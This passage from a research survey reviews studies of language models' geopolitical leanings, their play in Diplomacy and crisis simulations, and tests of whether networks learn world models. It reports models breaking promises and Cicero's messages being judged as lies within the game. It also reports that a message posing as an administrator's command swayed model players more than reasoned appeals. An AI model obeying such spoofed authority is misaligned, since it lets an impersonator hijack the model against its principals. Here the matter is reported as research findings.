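where θ is the voter's position in that session and ε is random variation. Two thresholds for each resolution turn *Z* into a vote. The number β measures how sharply a resolution divides the voters. If countries from every camp support a resolution equally, β is close to zero and the vote reveals little about anyone's position. If it splits the United States and its allies from most other countries, β is large and the vote counts for much more. Resolutions that recur from year to year keep the scale comparable over time.

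The table compares the models. The column for other resolutions is calculated from the published figures, and the distances from the five permanent members of the Security Council are averages for 2001 to 2025.

| Model | Support when the US opposed and China and Russia supported (2,104 resolutions) | Support for the other resolutions | Nearest permanent member | Distance from nearest | Distance from the US |
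|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 98% | Russia | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| Gemini | 83% | 92% | Russia | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 65% | 86% | Russia | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 39% | France | 0.41 | 1.5 |

Three models from American companies were closest to Russia, and a Chinese one was closest to France. These results support Chupilkin's conclusion that a developer's home country is a poor guide to its model's position, but they don't show that GPT-5 agrees with Russia about much. GPT-5 approved of nearly everything, whether or not the great powers were divided, and voting that way would put anyone far from the United States, which often votes no. On the simple agreement score, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude are instead closest to China, which also supports most resolutions. Claude's votes depended most on whether the great powers were divided. DeepSeek opposed 45 per cent of all the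 resolutions, but such divisions made almost no difference to its votes.

The resolutions' texts help to explain the high rates of support. All four models voted for a 2020 resolution on the right to food, as did 187 states, with two against. Such resolutions combine aims that few people reject with disputed provisions on trade, finance or international law. A government votes on the whole resolution and considers how its vote will affect its allies and its legal position. The models had been told in the prompt to forget about countries, and they seem mostly to have endorsed the aims.

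Chupilkin used one English prompt and collected one answer per resolution, so the study can't show whether a model would vote the same way twice. This matters most for DeepSeek, whose voting pattern is the hardest to explain.

### The same questions in 112 languages

For another study, Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, varied the language of the question. In September 2026, he asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements came in ten pairs. One pair, for example, described Western sanctions against Russia as unjustified and as justified. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, producing 67,200 ratings. The score for a language is

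$$\text{balance} = \text{average agreement with pro-Russian statements} - \text{average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements}$$

The balance can range from -100 to 100. If a model scored every pro-Russian statement 20 and every pro-Ukrainian statement 80, the balance would be -60.

The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, at -70 in Ukrainian, -54 in Swedish, -45 in Russian, -43 in Mandarin and -27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages and compared these scores with public opinion and government policy. Countries with more pro-Russian scores had more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and gave Ukraine less support in UN votes (0.38 across 183). Among 41 donors, those with more pro-Ukrainian scores gave more aid relative to the size of their economies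 (a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value). The three models ranked the countries in a broadly similar order.

Chupilkin suggests that each side's wartime messages may have spread through many languages and entered the models' training text, though he did not trace any through the data. If this propaganda were the main cause, Russian should score near the pro-Russian extreme, but its score is only three points from the average country's and more favourable to Ukraine than Mandarin's.

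Poor understanding may explain why some languages, such as Sango, lean less towards Ukraine. Models have read little text in Sango and may not understand the statements well. People who half understand a questionnaire tend to give middling answers, and if models do the same, the balance would move towards zero. Since every language leans towards Ukraine, that would look like a shift towards Russia. Machine translation could add to the problem, because no independent experts confirmed that the translations were equivalent. But poor understanding can't easily explain the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian or the 11-point gap between Swedish and Mandarin, since the models handle all four languages well, so the language of the question does seem to change the judgement.

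### The same policy with a different sponsor

A third study, *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), kept the language fixed and changed who supported a policy. Four models rated two fairly technical proposals from 0 to 100, a shared digital platform for customs and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. The prompt named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as the supporter, and the rest of the description stayed the same. Each combination of proposal and supporter was run ten times. In a second version, the models also had to give a short reason for their rating. In the table, the first number is the average rating without a reason and the second is the average with one.

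| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 / 82 | 79 / 83 | 67 / 70 | 63 / 66 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72 / 72 | 72 / 72 | 55 / 54 | 57 / 49 |
| Gemini | 85 / 85 | 83 / 81 | 50 / 69 | 36 / 52 |
| DeepSeek | 85 / 75 | 84 / 75 | 85 / 62 | 81 / 48 |

GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were closest to Russia in the voting study, but here they rated a proposal lower because Russia supported it. These results are compatible. The voting prompt gave the text of a resolution and told the models not to take any country's side, so they could approve of its aims, while here the sponsor's name gave them evidence about the proposal's purpose. A single score for a model's "geopolitical alignment" would hide this difference.

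Lowering a rating because of the sponsor is not necessarily bias. A government would be right to ask who supports a system for sharing reports of cyberattacks, since the sponsor might gain access to the data. The ratings Claude gave without reasons fit this logic fairly well. It rated the Chinese version of the customs platform 8 points lower than the American one, and the Russian version 1 point lower. It rated the Chinese and Russian versions of the cyberattack system a further 19 and 28 points lower. Gemini's ratings are harder to defend, because it took 48.5 points off the customs platform for Russian support alone.

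DeepSeek made almost no distinction between sponsors when it gave only a number. When it also had to give a reason, its rating of the Russian-backed proposals fell from 81 to 48, and its reasons mentioned lack of trust and possible "ulterior motives". It seems to have already had these associations but not used them when it gave only a number.

### One account of the world or many?

These shifts have two possible explanations. A model may have no consistent account of international politics, so that its answers just follow the wording of the prompt. Or it may represent the accounts of many different speakers and use the prompt to select which one to give. Under the second explanation, a question in Ukrainian gets an answer typical of Ukrainian writing because most people who write in Ukrainian support Ukraine. This explanation fits Andreas's argument that next-word prediction favours representing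 the writer.

The work on American lawmakers supports the idea that language models represent many speakers with different views. The probes were trained on prompts that named a speaker, the direction they found also identified the slant of news outlets, and steering along it changed the views expressed on many issues. The Security Council results also fit, because GPT-4o's votes depended on which country it was told to represent. The differences across languages fit too, since they roughly follow real differences in public opinion. A model without an organised representation of who believes what would be unlikely to vary in that way.

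Other results fit the theory badly. Asking DeepSeek for a reason changed its rating by 33 points, even though the language, proposal and sponsor were the same in both versions of the experiment. One could say that the request makes DeepSeek answer as a different speaker, such as a security analyst, but if every change in an answer counts as a change of speaker, no result could ever contradict the theory. Llama-2's votes for Biden when steered to the right also fit poorly.

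I think that models represent many speakers' positions, though imperfectly, and that the evidence leaves open whether they also have an account of events that stays the same whoever is speaking. Most of the statements about Ukraine concern motives and justice, on which Ukrainians and Russians disagree, so different ratings in different languages don't necessarily mean that the model's account of what happened is inconsistent. Factual questions are a better test, because a death toll that changes with the language of the question reflects more than a difference of opinion. In his study of languages, Chupilkin cites earlier work on how a user's language affects ChatGPT's estimates of deaths in conflicts.

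Researchers could also ask a model in Russian how a Ukrainian newspaper would rate each statement, and in Ukrainian how a Russian newspaper would. If the model represents both accounts and only switches between them, its predictions for each newspaper should be the same in both languages.

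## Playing Diplomacy and deciding in simulated crises

If a language model represents the positions of many governments, it might also be able to predict what another government will do next and act on that prediction. Researchers have tested this in the board game Diplomacy and in classroom crisis exercises. All the evidence comes from the models' moves, messages and explanations, not from their hidden states.

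Diplomacy is a game set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players each control one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, then all give their orders at the same time. A unit usually needs support from other units to take a defended province, and those units often belong to another player. Players therefore have to make agreements, which the rules do not enforce.

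A system that plays Diplomacy well may have learned from text how alliances form and break. But its skill may also come from training on thousands of games, an attached planning program, or a detailed analysis of the board in its prompt. Its results are weak evidence of learning from text unless we know which of these its designers used.

### Cicero's planner and its language model

The best-known Diplomacy system is Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* in 2022. It is old by now, but its design makes it unusually easy to see where each skill came from. A planning module chose the moves, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote messages to fit them. The process had five steps:

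1. The planner predicted every other player's orders from the board and from Cicero's conversations.
2. It chose the orders that would serve Cicero best against those predictions.
3. For the player Cicero was talking to, it listed the moves that player might plausibly make and picked the one most useful to Cicero.
4. The language model received both sets of moves, called intents, along with the board and the conversation, and wrote a message consistent with them.
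5. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, for example, the language model might generate a message asking Austria for support. It did not have to work out whether the move was legal or wise.

The planner's predictions combined what people tend to do with what would benefit them. In simplified form, the probability that a player chooses action *a* is

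$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where τ is the prediction of a network that had learned to imitate human players, *Q* is the action's expected value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the imitation. Suppose England has promised to withdraw, and the imitation network gives an 80 per cent chance that it will and a 20 per cent chance that it will attack. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to England and λ is 0.05, the predicted chance of an attack rises to 65 per cent. If λ is 0.5, it rises only to 23 per cent. The conversation affects τ but not the estimates of value, which came from a network that had learned by playing the game against itself.

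Bakhtin and colleagues also tested the language model with less information. Experts judged its messages in 126 game situations, before any filtering.

| Information given to the language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither board nor plan | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Board and plan | 87% | 93% | 37% |

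This is one of the few direct tests of how much a model depends on being given a description of the board. The model had trained on messages from 40,408 Diplomacy games, but without that description only 62 per cent of its messages passed the consistency check. Those probably include many that could hardly fail, such as a simple "thanks".

Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players did not know that one of them was a machine. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, against 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. This is weak evidence about what models learn from text alone, because Cicero's strategy came from the planner and its self-play, and even its language model had trained on records of the game.

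### What negotiation added

A system can also beat people at Diplomacy without using language. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament that allowed no messages. Two versions of a related planning system had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

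Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how much Cicero's messages contributed to its play. They ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers, but only three copies could send messages. Those three sent normal messages in some games, only messages about moves in others, and random messages from old games between people in the rest.

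The kind of message made almost no difference. Messages about moves did best, but they gained only an estimated 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a 95 per cent interval from -0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. However, all seven players used the same planner, so they may have been able to anticipate one another without talking. Messages might matter more in games with people.

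Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. For each of the seven powers, Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did.

In these games, people wrote down their planned moves before negotiating, so the researchers could count a message as persuasive if the recipient then gave an order that the sender had suggested and the recipient had not planned. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9 per cent of its attempts. Poor negotiating may explain Cicero's lower rate, but the players also knew that machines were taking part and became good at spotting them. They judged 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages to be lies, twice the share for messages from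 people, although Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other.

### Unmodified models and their prompts

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, removed the planner and the special training. They built a harness, a program that runs the game and describes it in text, so that an ordinary language model can play the full game with negotiation. Much of the help moved into the prompt, which supplies:

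- the position of every unit and the owner of every supply centre
- the neighbouring provinces of each of the player's units, and who occupies them
- the nearest enemy units and the nearest centres to capture, with the shortest path to each
- a list of legal moves, including supports for the player's own units
- past orders from all seven powers and their results
- the current messages, and the model's own notes on its goals and its relations with the other powers

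The model still has to work out how to support another player's units, because the list of legal moves leaves out those orders. It also has to decide whom to trust and what to attack. The basic instructions do include some strategic advice, which is to expand aggressively and avoid leaving units where they are.

In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The score combines survival, territory and the speed of any victory:

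$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + \text{centres} + (Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

The last term applies only to a winner. Judging by the published scores, years appear to count from 1900. France would score 35 if it survived with ten centres until the games end in 1925, and 48 if it won in 1920 with 18 centres.

OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi-K2 40.6 and Llama-3.3-70B 38.1. The smallest models did worst. Mistral-Small averaged 31.1 and Gemma 3 12B averaged 29.4, which is what France would get for surviving with four or five centres. Larger models are therefore better at using the information they receive. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may play much better.

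Between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid, even though the prompt listed most of the legal ones. Othello-GPT had no such list and almost never predicted an illegal move, but it had trained on millions of games. These models evidently did not learn Diplomacy's rules from general text as reliably as Othello-GPT learned Othello's from those games.

The order history is the only part of this help that Duffy and colleagues tried removing. When they replayed a single phase many times with Devstral-Small playing every power, more of its orders succeeded without the history. They had noticed that models tended to be influenced by earlier orders, so the history may have encouraged copying. Adding a second, shorter list of possible moves also helped. They did not try removing the positions, the paths or all the legal moves, so the results don't show how well a model would keep track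 of the board by itself.

Another simple test would be to give the model a false detail about the board. Duffy and colleagues print an example in which the path from Venice to Vienna runs through Tyrolia and Bohemia, although Tyrolia borders Vienna on the standard map. A model that had learned the map in training would take the shorter route.

Strategic advice in the prompt also had a large effect. Forceful instructions to attack, together with more examples of support orders, raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10. The same kind of prompt cut the share of Mistral-Small's orders that left a unit in place from 59 to 24 per cent. The smaller models could carry out an aggressive strategy, but did not adopt one until the prompt told them to.

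### Promises and threats between models

Diplomacy should also show whether models understand other players' interests, but the evidence from the harness is hard to interpret. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in four models' messages and check whether the models kept them. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke about 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 about 51 per cent. All four models broke promises of support far more often than promises of neutrality, which the researchers take as a sign that models understand the strategic cost of a promise. But some of these broken promises may have been mistakes, because GPT-4o also counted a failure to give promised support as a broken promise, and only about half of the models' orders to support an attack succeeded.

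Duffy and colleagues also describe two games in which Kimi-K2 behaved very differently. As France, it threatened and then invaded an Italy run by Devstral-Small. As Turkey, it gave in to demands from a Russia run by o3, even when it could have defended itself. They suggest that Kimi-K2 was assessing its opponents in some way. But France was already dominant in the first game and Turkey was under pressure in the second, so Kimi-K2 may have been responding to its position on the board rather than to its opponent.

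In a separate experiment, models playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile powers, all run by Mistral-Small. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy had little effect. A message posing as an administrator's command to obey shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the best ordinary strategy, which shows that a model can change sides without weighing its country's interests.

### Training a language model on the game

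*DipLLM* (2025) helps to separate what a language model can already do in Diplomacy from what it can learn by training on the game. Xu, Chai and colleagues further trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to play without messages. An older Diplomacy program generated the games, and a planning algorithm related to Cicero's estimated the value of each move. The model then learned to favour the moves with higher estimated values.

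A player can control up to 34 units, each with about 26 possible orders, so the number of combinations is enormous. Xu and colleagues had the model choose orders for one unit at a time, based on the orders it had already chosen. They tested this method and the training separately, against six copies of a program called DipNet. A player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. A player with ten centres, facing six players with four each, would score 100/196, or 51 per cent. Seven equally skilled players would each average 14.3 per cent.

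| How the model chose orders | Trained on games | Score | Wins | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units at once | No | 0.2% | 0% | 95.7% |
| All units at once | Yes | 0.8% | 0% | 80.8% |
| One unit at a time | No | 9.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| One unit at a time | Yes | 29.4% | 25.2% | 29.0% |

Before training on the game, Llama scored less than an equal share even when it saw the board and chose one order at a time. Training roughly tripled its score. In games with a mix of opponents, the trained model also scored slightly higher than Cicero's move-choosing network, 23.0 per cent against 20.8 per cent, when neither used a planner during play.

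Training on text may still have helped Llama learn the game. DipNet played better at first, but Llama overtook it after the researchers trained both systems further on the same 100 games. But Llama is more than 25 times larger than DipNet, which could explain its faster learning. A fairer comparison would use a network of Llama's size that had not been trained on text.

### Students and models in the same crises

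Crisis exercises depend less than Diplomacy on mastering unfamiliar rules. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities in four simulations. These covered the Middle East, the dispute between the United States and China over trade and Taiwan, the Arctic and Greenland, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a government or an organisation, such as Japan or the American Red Cross, and in each round chose one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. The models received the same background material and lists, and also had to explain their choices.

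The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students, based on 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second. The wildfire exercise had only one round.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

The lists had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Four models clearly did better than that in the first round, but none did in the second. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops. A simpler explanation is that the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas the published prompt covers both rounds at once. If the models were never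 told those results, they had little chance of reacting as the students did.

Each role also seems to have had only one group of students. Two groups might have agreed with each other only half the time, in which case 54 per cent would be as close to human choices as anyone could get.

Instructors had graded the options by severity, and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Solopova and colleagues call this escalation, but a severe action isn't always hostile. In the list for the United States, lifting all trade restrictions on Chinese goods has the same grade as military operations against China. A rise in average severity may therefore come from bolder concessions as well as bolder threats.

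The models' explanations were more alike than their choices. GPT-4o sorted the explanations by their main argument and put 34 to 38 per cent of each model's under stability and de-escalation. The researchers conclude that the models favour cooperation and rarely reason like adversaries. However, that category also includes deterrence and the balance of power, which are standard arguments for confronting a rival. The researchers did not analyse explanations from students, so it isn't clear that people would have argued differently.

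### Why agreement can come from imitation

A model can choose the same action as a group of students without working out how the other side will respond. In the first round of the Taiwan exercise, Claude, Gemini and the students playing the United States all chose to send a ship through the Taiwan Strait to assert freedom of navigation. The US Navy does this regularly and newspapers report it, so the students had probably read about it. The models may have predicted that China would tolerate the move, or they may have picked the option that most resembled descriptions of American policy in their training text.

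The models' agreement with one another fits this explanation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the six models scored 0.41, and adding the students lowered the score only to 0.39. Solopova and colleagues suggest that shared training is one reason the models are similar. The models agreed most with the students in the wildfire exercise, where the sensible responses are familiar from many earlier disasters, though the lack of a second round may also have raised agreement.

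Agreement also does not show that a choice was good, because nobody knows how these simulated crises would have ended. Forecasts about the recent war in the Middle East could at least be checked against what happened. Imitation would be harder in an exercise with invented countries and unfamiliar interests, especially if the usual response would clearly be a mistake.

### Probing for an opponent's next move

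Cicero's predictions about other players are easy to inspect because its planner calculates them explicitly. An ordinary language model has no such planner. To find out whether it forms similar predictions, researchers could fit a probe to its hidden states as it reads a negotiation and test whether the probe can identify the other player's intended move. The prompt must not state that move, and the probe should do better than a formula that uses only the board and the words of the messages. Otherwise, the probe may have learned only that Germany usually moves to Denmark, or that a player who promises to move to Sweden often does.

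Lies would be the most useful cases. If Germany promises England that it will move to Sweden but plans to attack Norway, a probe that detected the planned attack would have found something that contradicts Germany's message. The games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran include people's plans from before each negotiation, but their software flagged only 98 messages as broken commitments by people, and it was wrong about half the time. The much larger collection of games used to train Cicero contains messages and final orders, but not the players' private plans.

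A brief search found no study that probes for an opponent's intended move in this way. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) examines how people and models negotiate, but it too includes the board and the latest orders in the prompt.

If such a probe worked, researchers could next change the hidden state so that it encoded an attack on Norway instead of a move to Sweden, leave the prompt unchanged, and see whether England defended Norway. Diplomacy suits this test because its rules are fixed, so a program can work out which orders would stop the attack.

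## Testing for the mechanism behind correct answers

A program can check a Diplomacy order against the rules, but we can't tell from a legal or even a winning order how a system arrived at it. The same is true of a correct forecast. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a hospital study in which an algorithm rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die. The data supported this rating, but only because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rating to decide whom to send home would have removed the treatment that kept these patients' risk low.

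A language model could contain many regularities of this kind about economies and wars. Researchers have mostly tested whether a system has learned the process behind its data by using small worlds whose rules they know completely. Much of the evidence comes from networks trained on routes, games or orbits rather than general text, and most of it is about their behaviour.

### Why next-step accuracy is a weak test

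*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. It would score almost perfectly on a common test of game-playing networks, which measures the share of predicted moves that are legal.

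Vafa and colleagues prove that a system whose next-step predictions are always exactly right must have recovered the rules. But a system that is nearly always right may still be far from recovering them, because two positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before they differ. They therefore propose two measures, for worlds with a finite number of states, that test beyond the next step.

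**Compression** tests whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. The tester lets the model continue one history and checks whether it would accept the same continuation after the other. A single mismatch counts as a failure for that pair.

**Distinction** tests whether a model separates histories that lead to different states. For any two different states, some continuations are legal from one but not from the other. The tester compares these true differences with the differences in what the model accepts:

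$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{model's differences that are real}}{\text{all the model's differences}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true differences the model reproduces}}{\text{all true differences}}$$

The random Connect Four program treats all histories alike, so it gets a perfect score for compression but zero for recall.

### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues generated routes between the start and end points of real Manhattan taxi rides, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained networks to predict the next item. They trained one network only on shortest routes, another on the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random routes. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

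The networks gave valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new journeys, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Linear probes could usually recover the current intersection from their hidden states. The new measures gave very different results.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
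|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also drew the street map implied by the answers of the network trained on random routes. They used real streets wherever they could and added an invented one only when a route required it. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. The researchers then drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the network's own error rate, and it was much closer to the real one. The network's errors therefore don't look like occasional mistakes in using an accurate map.

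The practical effects appeared when the researchers forced detours. They sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. For the network trained on shortest routes, detours at 1 per cent of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99 to 66 per cent, and detours at 10 per cent of turns cut it to 6 per cent. Its training routes averaged about 40 steps, so detours at 1 per cent of turns would interrupt roughly a third of journeys. About that share failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most routes. The network trained on random routes coped far better, completing 51 per cent of its journeys even with detours at three-quarters of turns.

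The compression scores depend on how probable a turn must be for the network to count as accepting it. Vafa and colleagues required at least 1 per cent, so a turn given 1.1 per cent after one history and 0.9 per cent after another counts as a mismatch. With a threshold of 0.01 per cent, the network trained on random routes scores 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for recall, which suggests a much more coherent map. The network trained on shortest routes still does poorly, at 0.36 and 0.29. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that uses adversarial sequences and needs no such threshold.

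Othello-GPT also does better with random data, scoring 0.98 for compression when trained on random games and 0.00 when trained on championship games. Random data may help partly because there was more of it, with 91 million random routes and only 2.9 million shortest ones. But skilled players also avoid most legal moves, so records of their games contain little evidence of what would follow an unusual move. Text about economies and wars has the same gap, because central banks rarely raise interest rates in a deep slump and generals rarely order attacks that they expect to fail.

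### Seating puzzles for general language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles in which clues determine where three people sit. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one possible arrangement, but scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for recall. The low compression score means that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, GPT-4 usually gave conflicting answers about whether some further clue was possible. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score, 0.53.

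These scores may overstate the incoherence. The researchers tried five further clues for each pair, and one conflict was enough to fail it. Suppose a model tracked the state correctly but made independent slips in a tenth of its answers. It would pass only

$$(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)^5 \approx 0.37$$

of the pairs. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and current reasoning models may do much better.

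### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Three of the same researchers worked on *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which tests how a network adapts to new tasks. Their example comes from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs many other kinds of motion:

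$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics, they used what they call an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data allow many. Unlike a linear probe, this test does not examine hidden states. It has five steps:

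1. The tester specifies the true state. For a planet and its star, this consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. She creates 100 small tasks, each with 100 solved examples, in which the answer is a simple function of the state.
3. She trains a separate copy of the network further on each task.
4. She runs all the copies on the same new inputs.
5. She checks which inputs tend to get similar answers across the copies, and compares the pattern with that of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state.

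A hundred examples are consistent with many functions, so a new input has no single correct answer. But a network that relies on the state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states, whatever the task.

In a world with finitely many states and yes-or-no answers, the probe reduces to two probabilities:

$$R = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same state}) \qquad D = P(\text{different answers} \mid \text{different states})$$

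The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The scores correspond closely to compression and distinction, but they measure how the network learns new tasks.

The orbit network did badly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers then trained it further to predict gravitational force, supplying the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. On a larger set of simulated systems, they used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predicted forces. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One contained a single mass and left out distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

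The results for Othello are less clear-cut. A network trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for *R* and 0.62 for *D*, while an untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet when the researchers then trained both to say which colour had more discs, the first was right 96 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent. Learning to predict moves had therefore taught the first network something useful about the board. That network was especially likely to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same legal moves. It seems to represent the board in enough detail to predict legal moves, but to represent the rest less precisely.

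The paper also reports a small test of general language models. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 450 positions from each of five simulated solar systems, along with the size of the force at ten of those positions, and had to estimate it at the rest. Most of their estimates were poor. But the prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so the models first had to recognise what the numbers were. The test is therefore better evidence about whether the models notice where Newton's law applies than about whether they know the law, which they can presumably recite.

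### Was the training set-up to blame?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of avoidable choices in its design. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens for neighbouring intervals started out unrelated, so the network had to learn from data that the intervals were close together. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the network's token vectors, it recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and small-scale detail was badly distorted. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute accurate distances, so it has little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

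They replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. To get from there to Newton, they also limited how far back the network could look. Over a short interval Δ*t*, Newton's mechanics gives a planet's next position from its last two:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,r_t}{\lVert r_t \rVert^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

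Here *r* is the planet's position relative to the star and *M* is the star's mass. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can continue the curve, but one given only a few recent positions has to compute the last term, which comes from the force. Liu and colleagues report that the network develops representations of Newtonian force when its input is this short.

This is a good reply to any claim that training on prediction can never teach a mechanism, but it gives less reason for optimism about economics. Liu and colleagues' benchmark keeps the star's mass fixed, whereas the original study varied it. Language models also read numbers as tokens and see long stretches of text, the two conditions that Liu and colleagues had to change. A short context window would not suit an economy either, since households and firms act on long memories and on expectations about the future.

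### Keeping only what the task needs

A network may also discard parts of the state because its task doesn't require them. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) illustrates this with a text about objects in boxes. A model can report how many objects each box holds by tracking only the counts, but it must track the key's location to predict what each box will contain after someone moves the key.

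A theory of state abstraction from reinforcement learning can be used to distinguish three levels of detail in a model's representation of the world. The most complete representation preserves how the world changes after every action. A coarser one preserves only how good each action is in the long run, and the coarsest preserves only which action is best. A model with the coarsest representation could recommend the right interest rate to a central bank every time without representing what would happen to employment if the bank ignored the advice.

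Li and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model plans how to move objects between containers to reach a desired arrangement. Further training raised the success rate of Llama 2 13B from 3 to 88 per cent and that of Mistral 7B from 2 to 92 per cent. They then used small neural networks, called probes, to recover information from the models' hidden states. In models that could do the task, the probes recovered information about the goal, such as which object to move next, better than they recovered a full description of the world. Models that performed close to chance did not preserve any of the three levels of description well.

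This may help explain why Othello-GPT's board was so easy to find. As Li and colleagues point out, the list of legal moves reveals most of an Othello board, so predicting those moves requires much of the information on the board. Predicting the next word of a news report about inflation may require far less information about the economy. A model may also form a representation but not use it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that models may be unable to use what they represent about a prompt in later predictions, though its title indicates that worked examples can help.

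### What this means for economists

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, call the evidence that language models learn world models "at best mixed". They argue that economists can't predict where a model will go wrong and shouldn't assume that its errors are random noise around an accurate picture of the world. They therefore recommend treating the model as a black box and taking precautions that work however it works internally.

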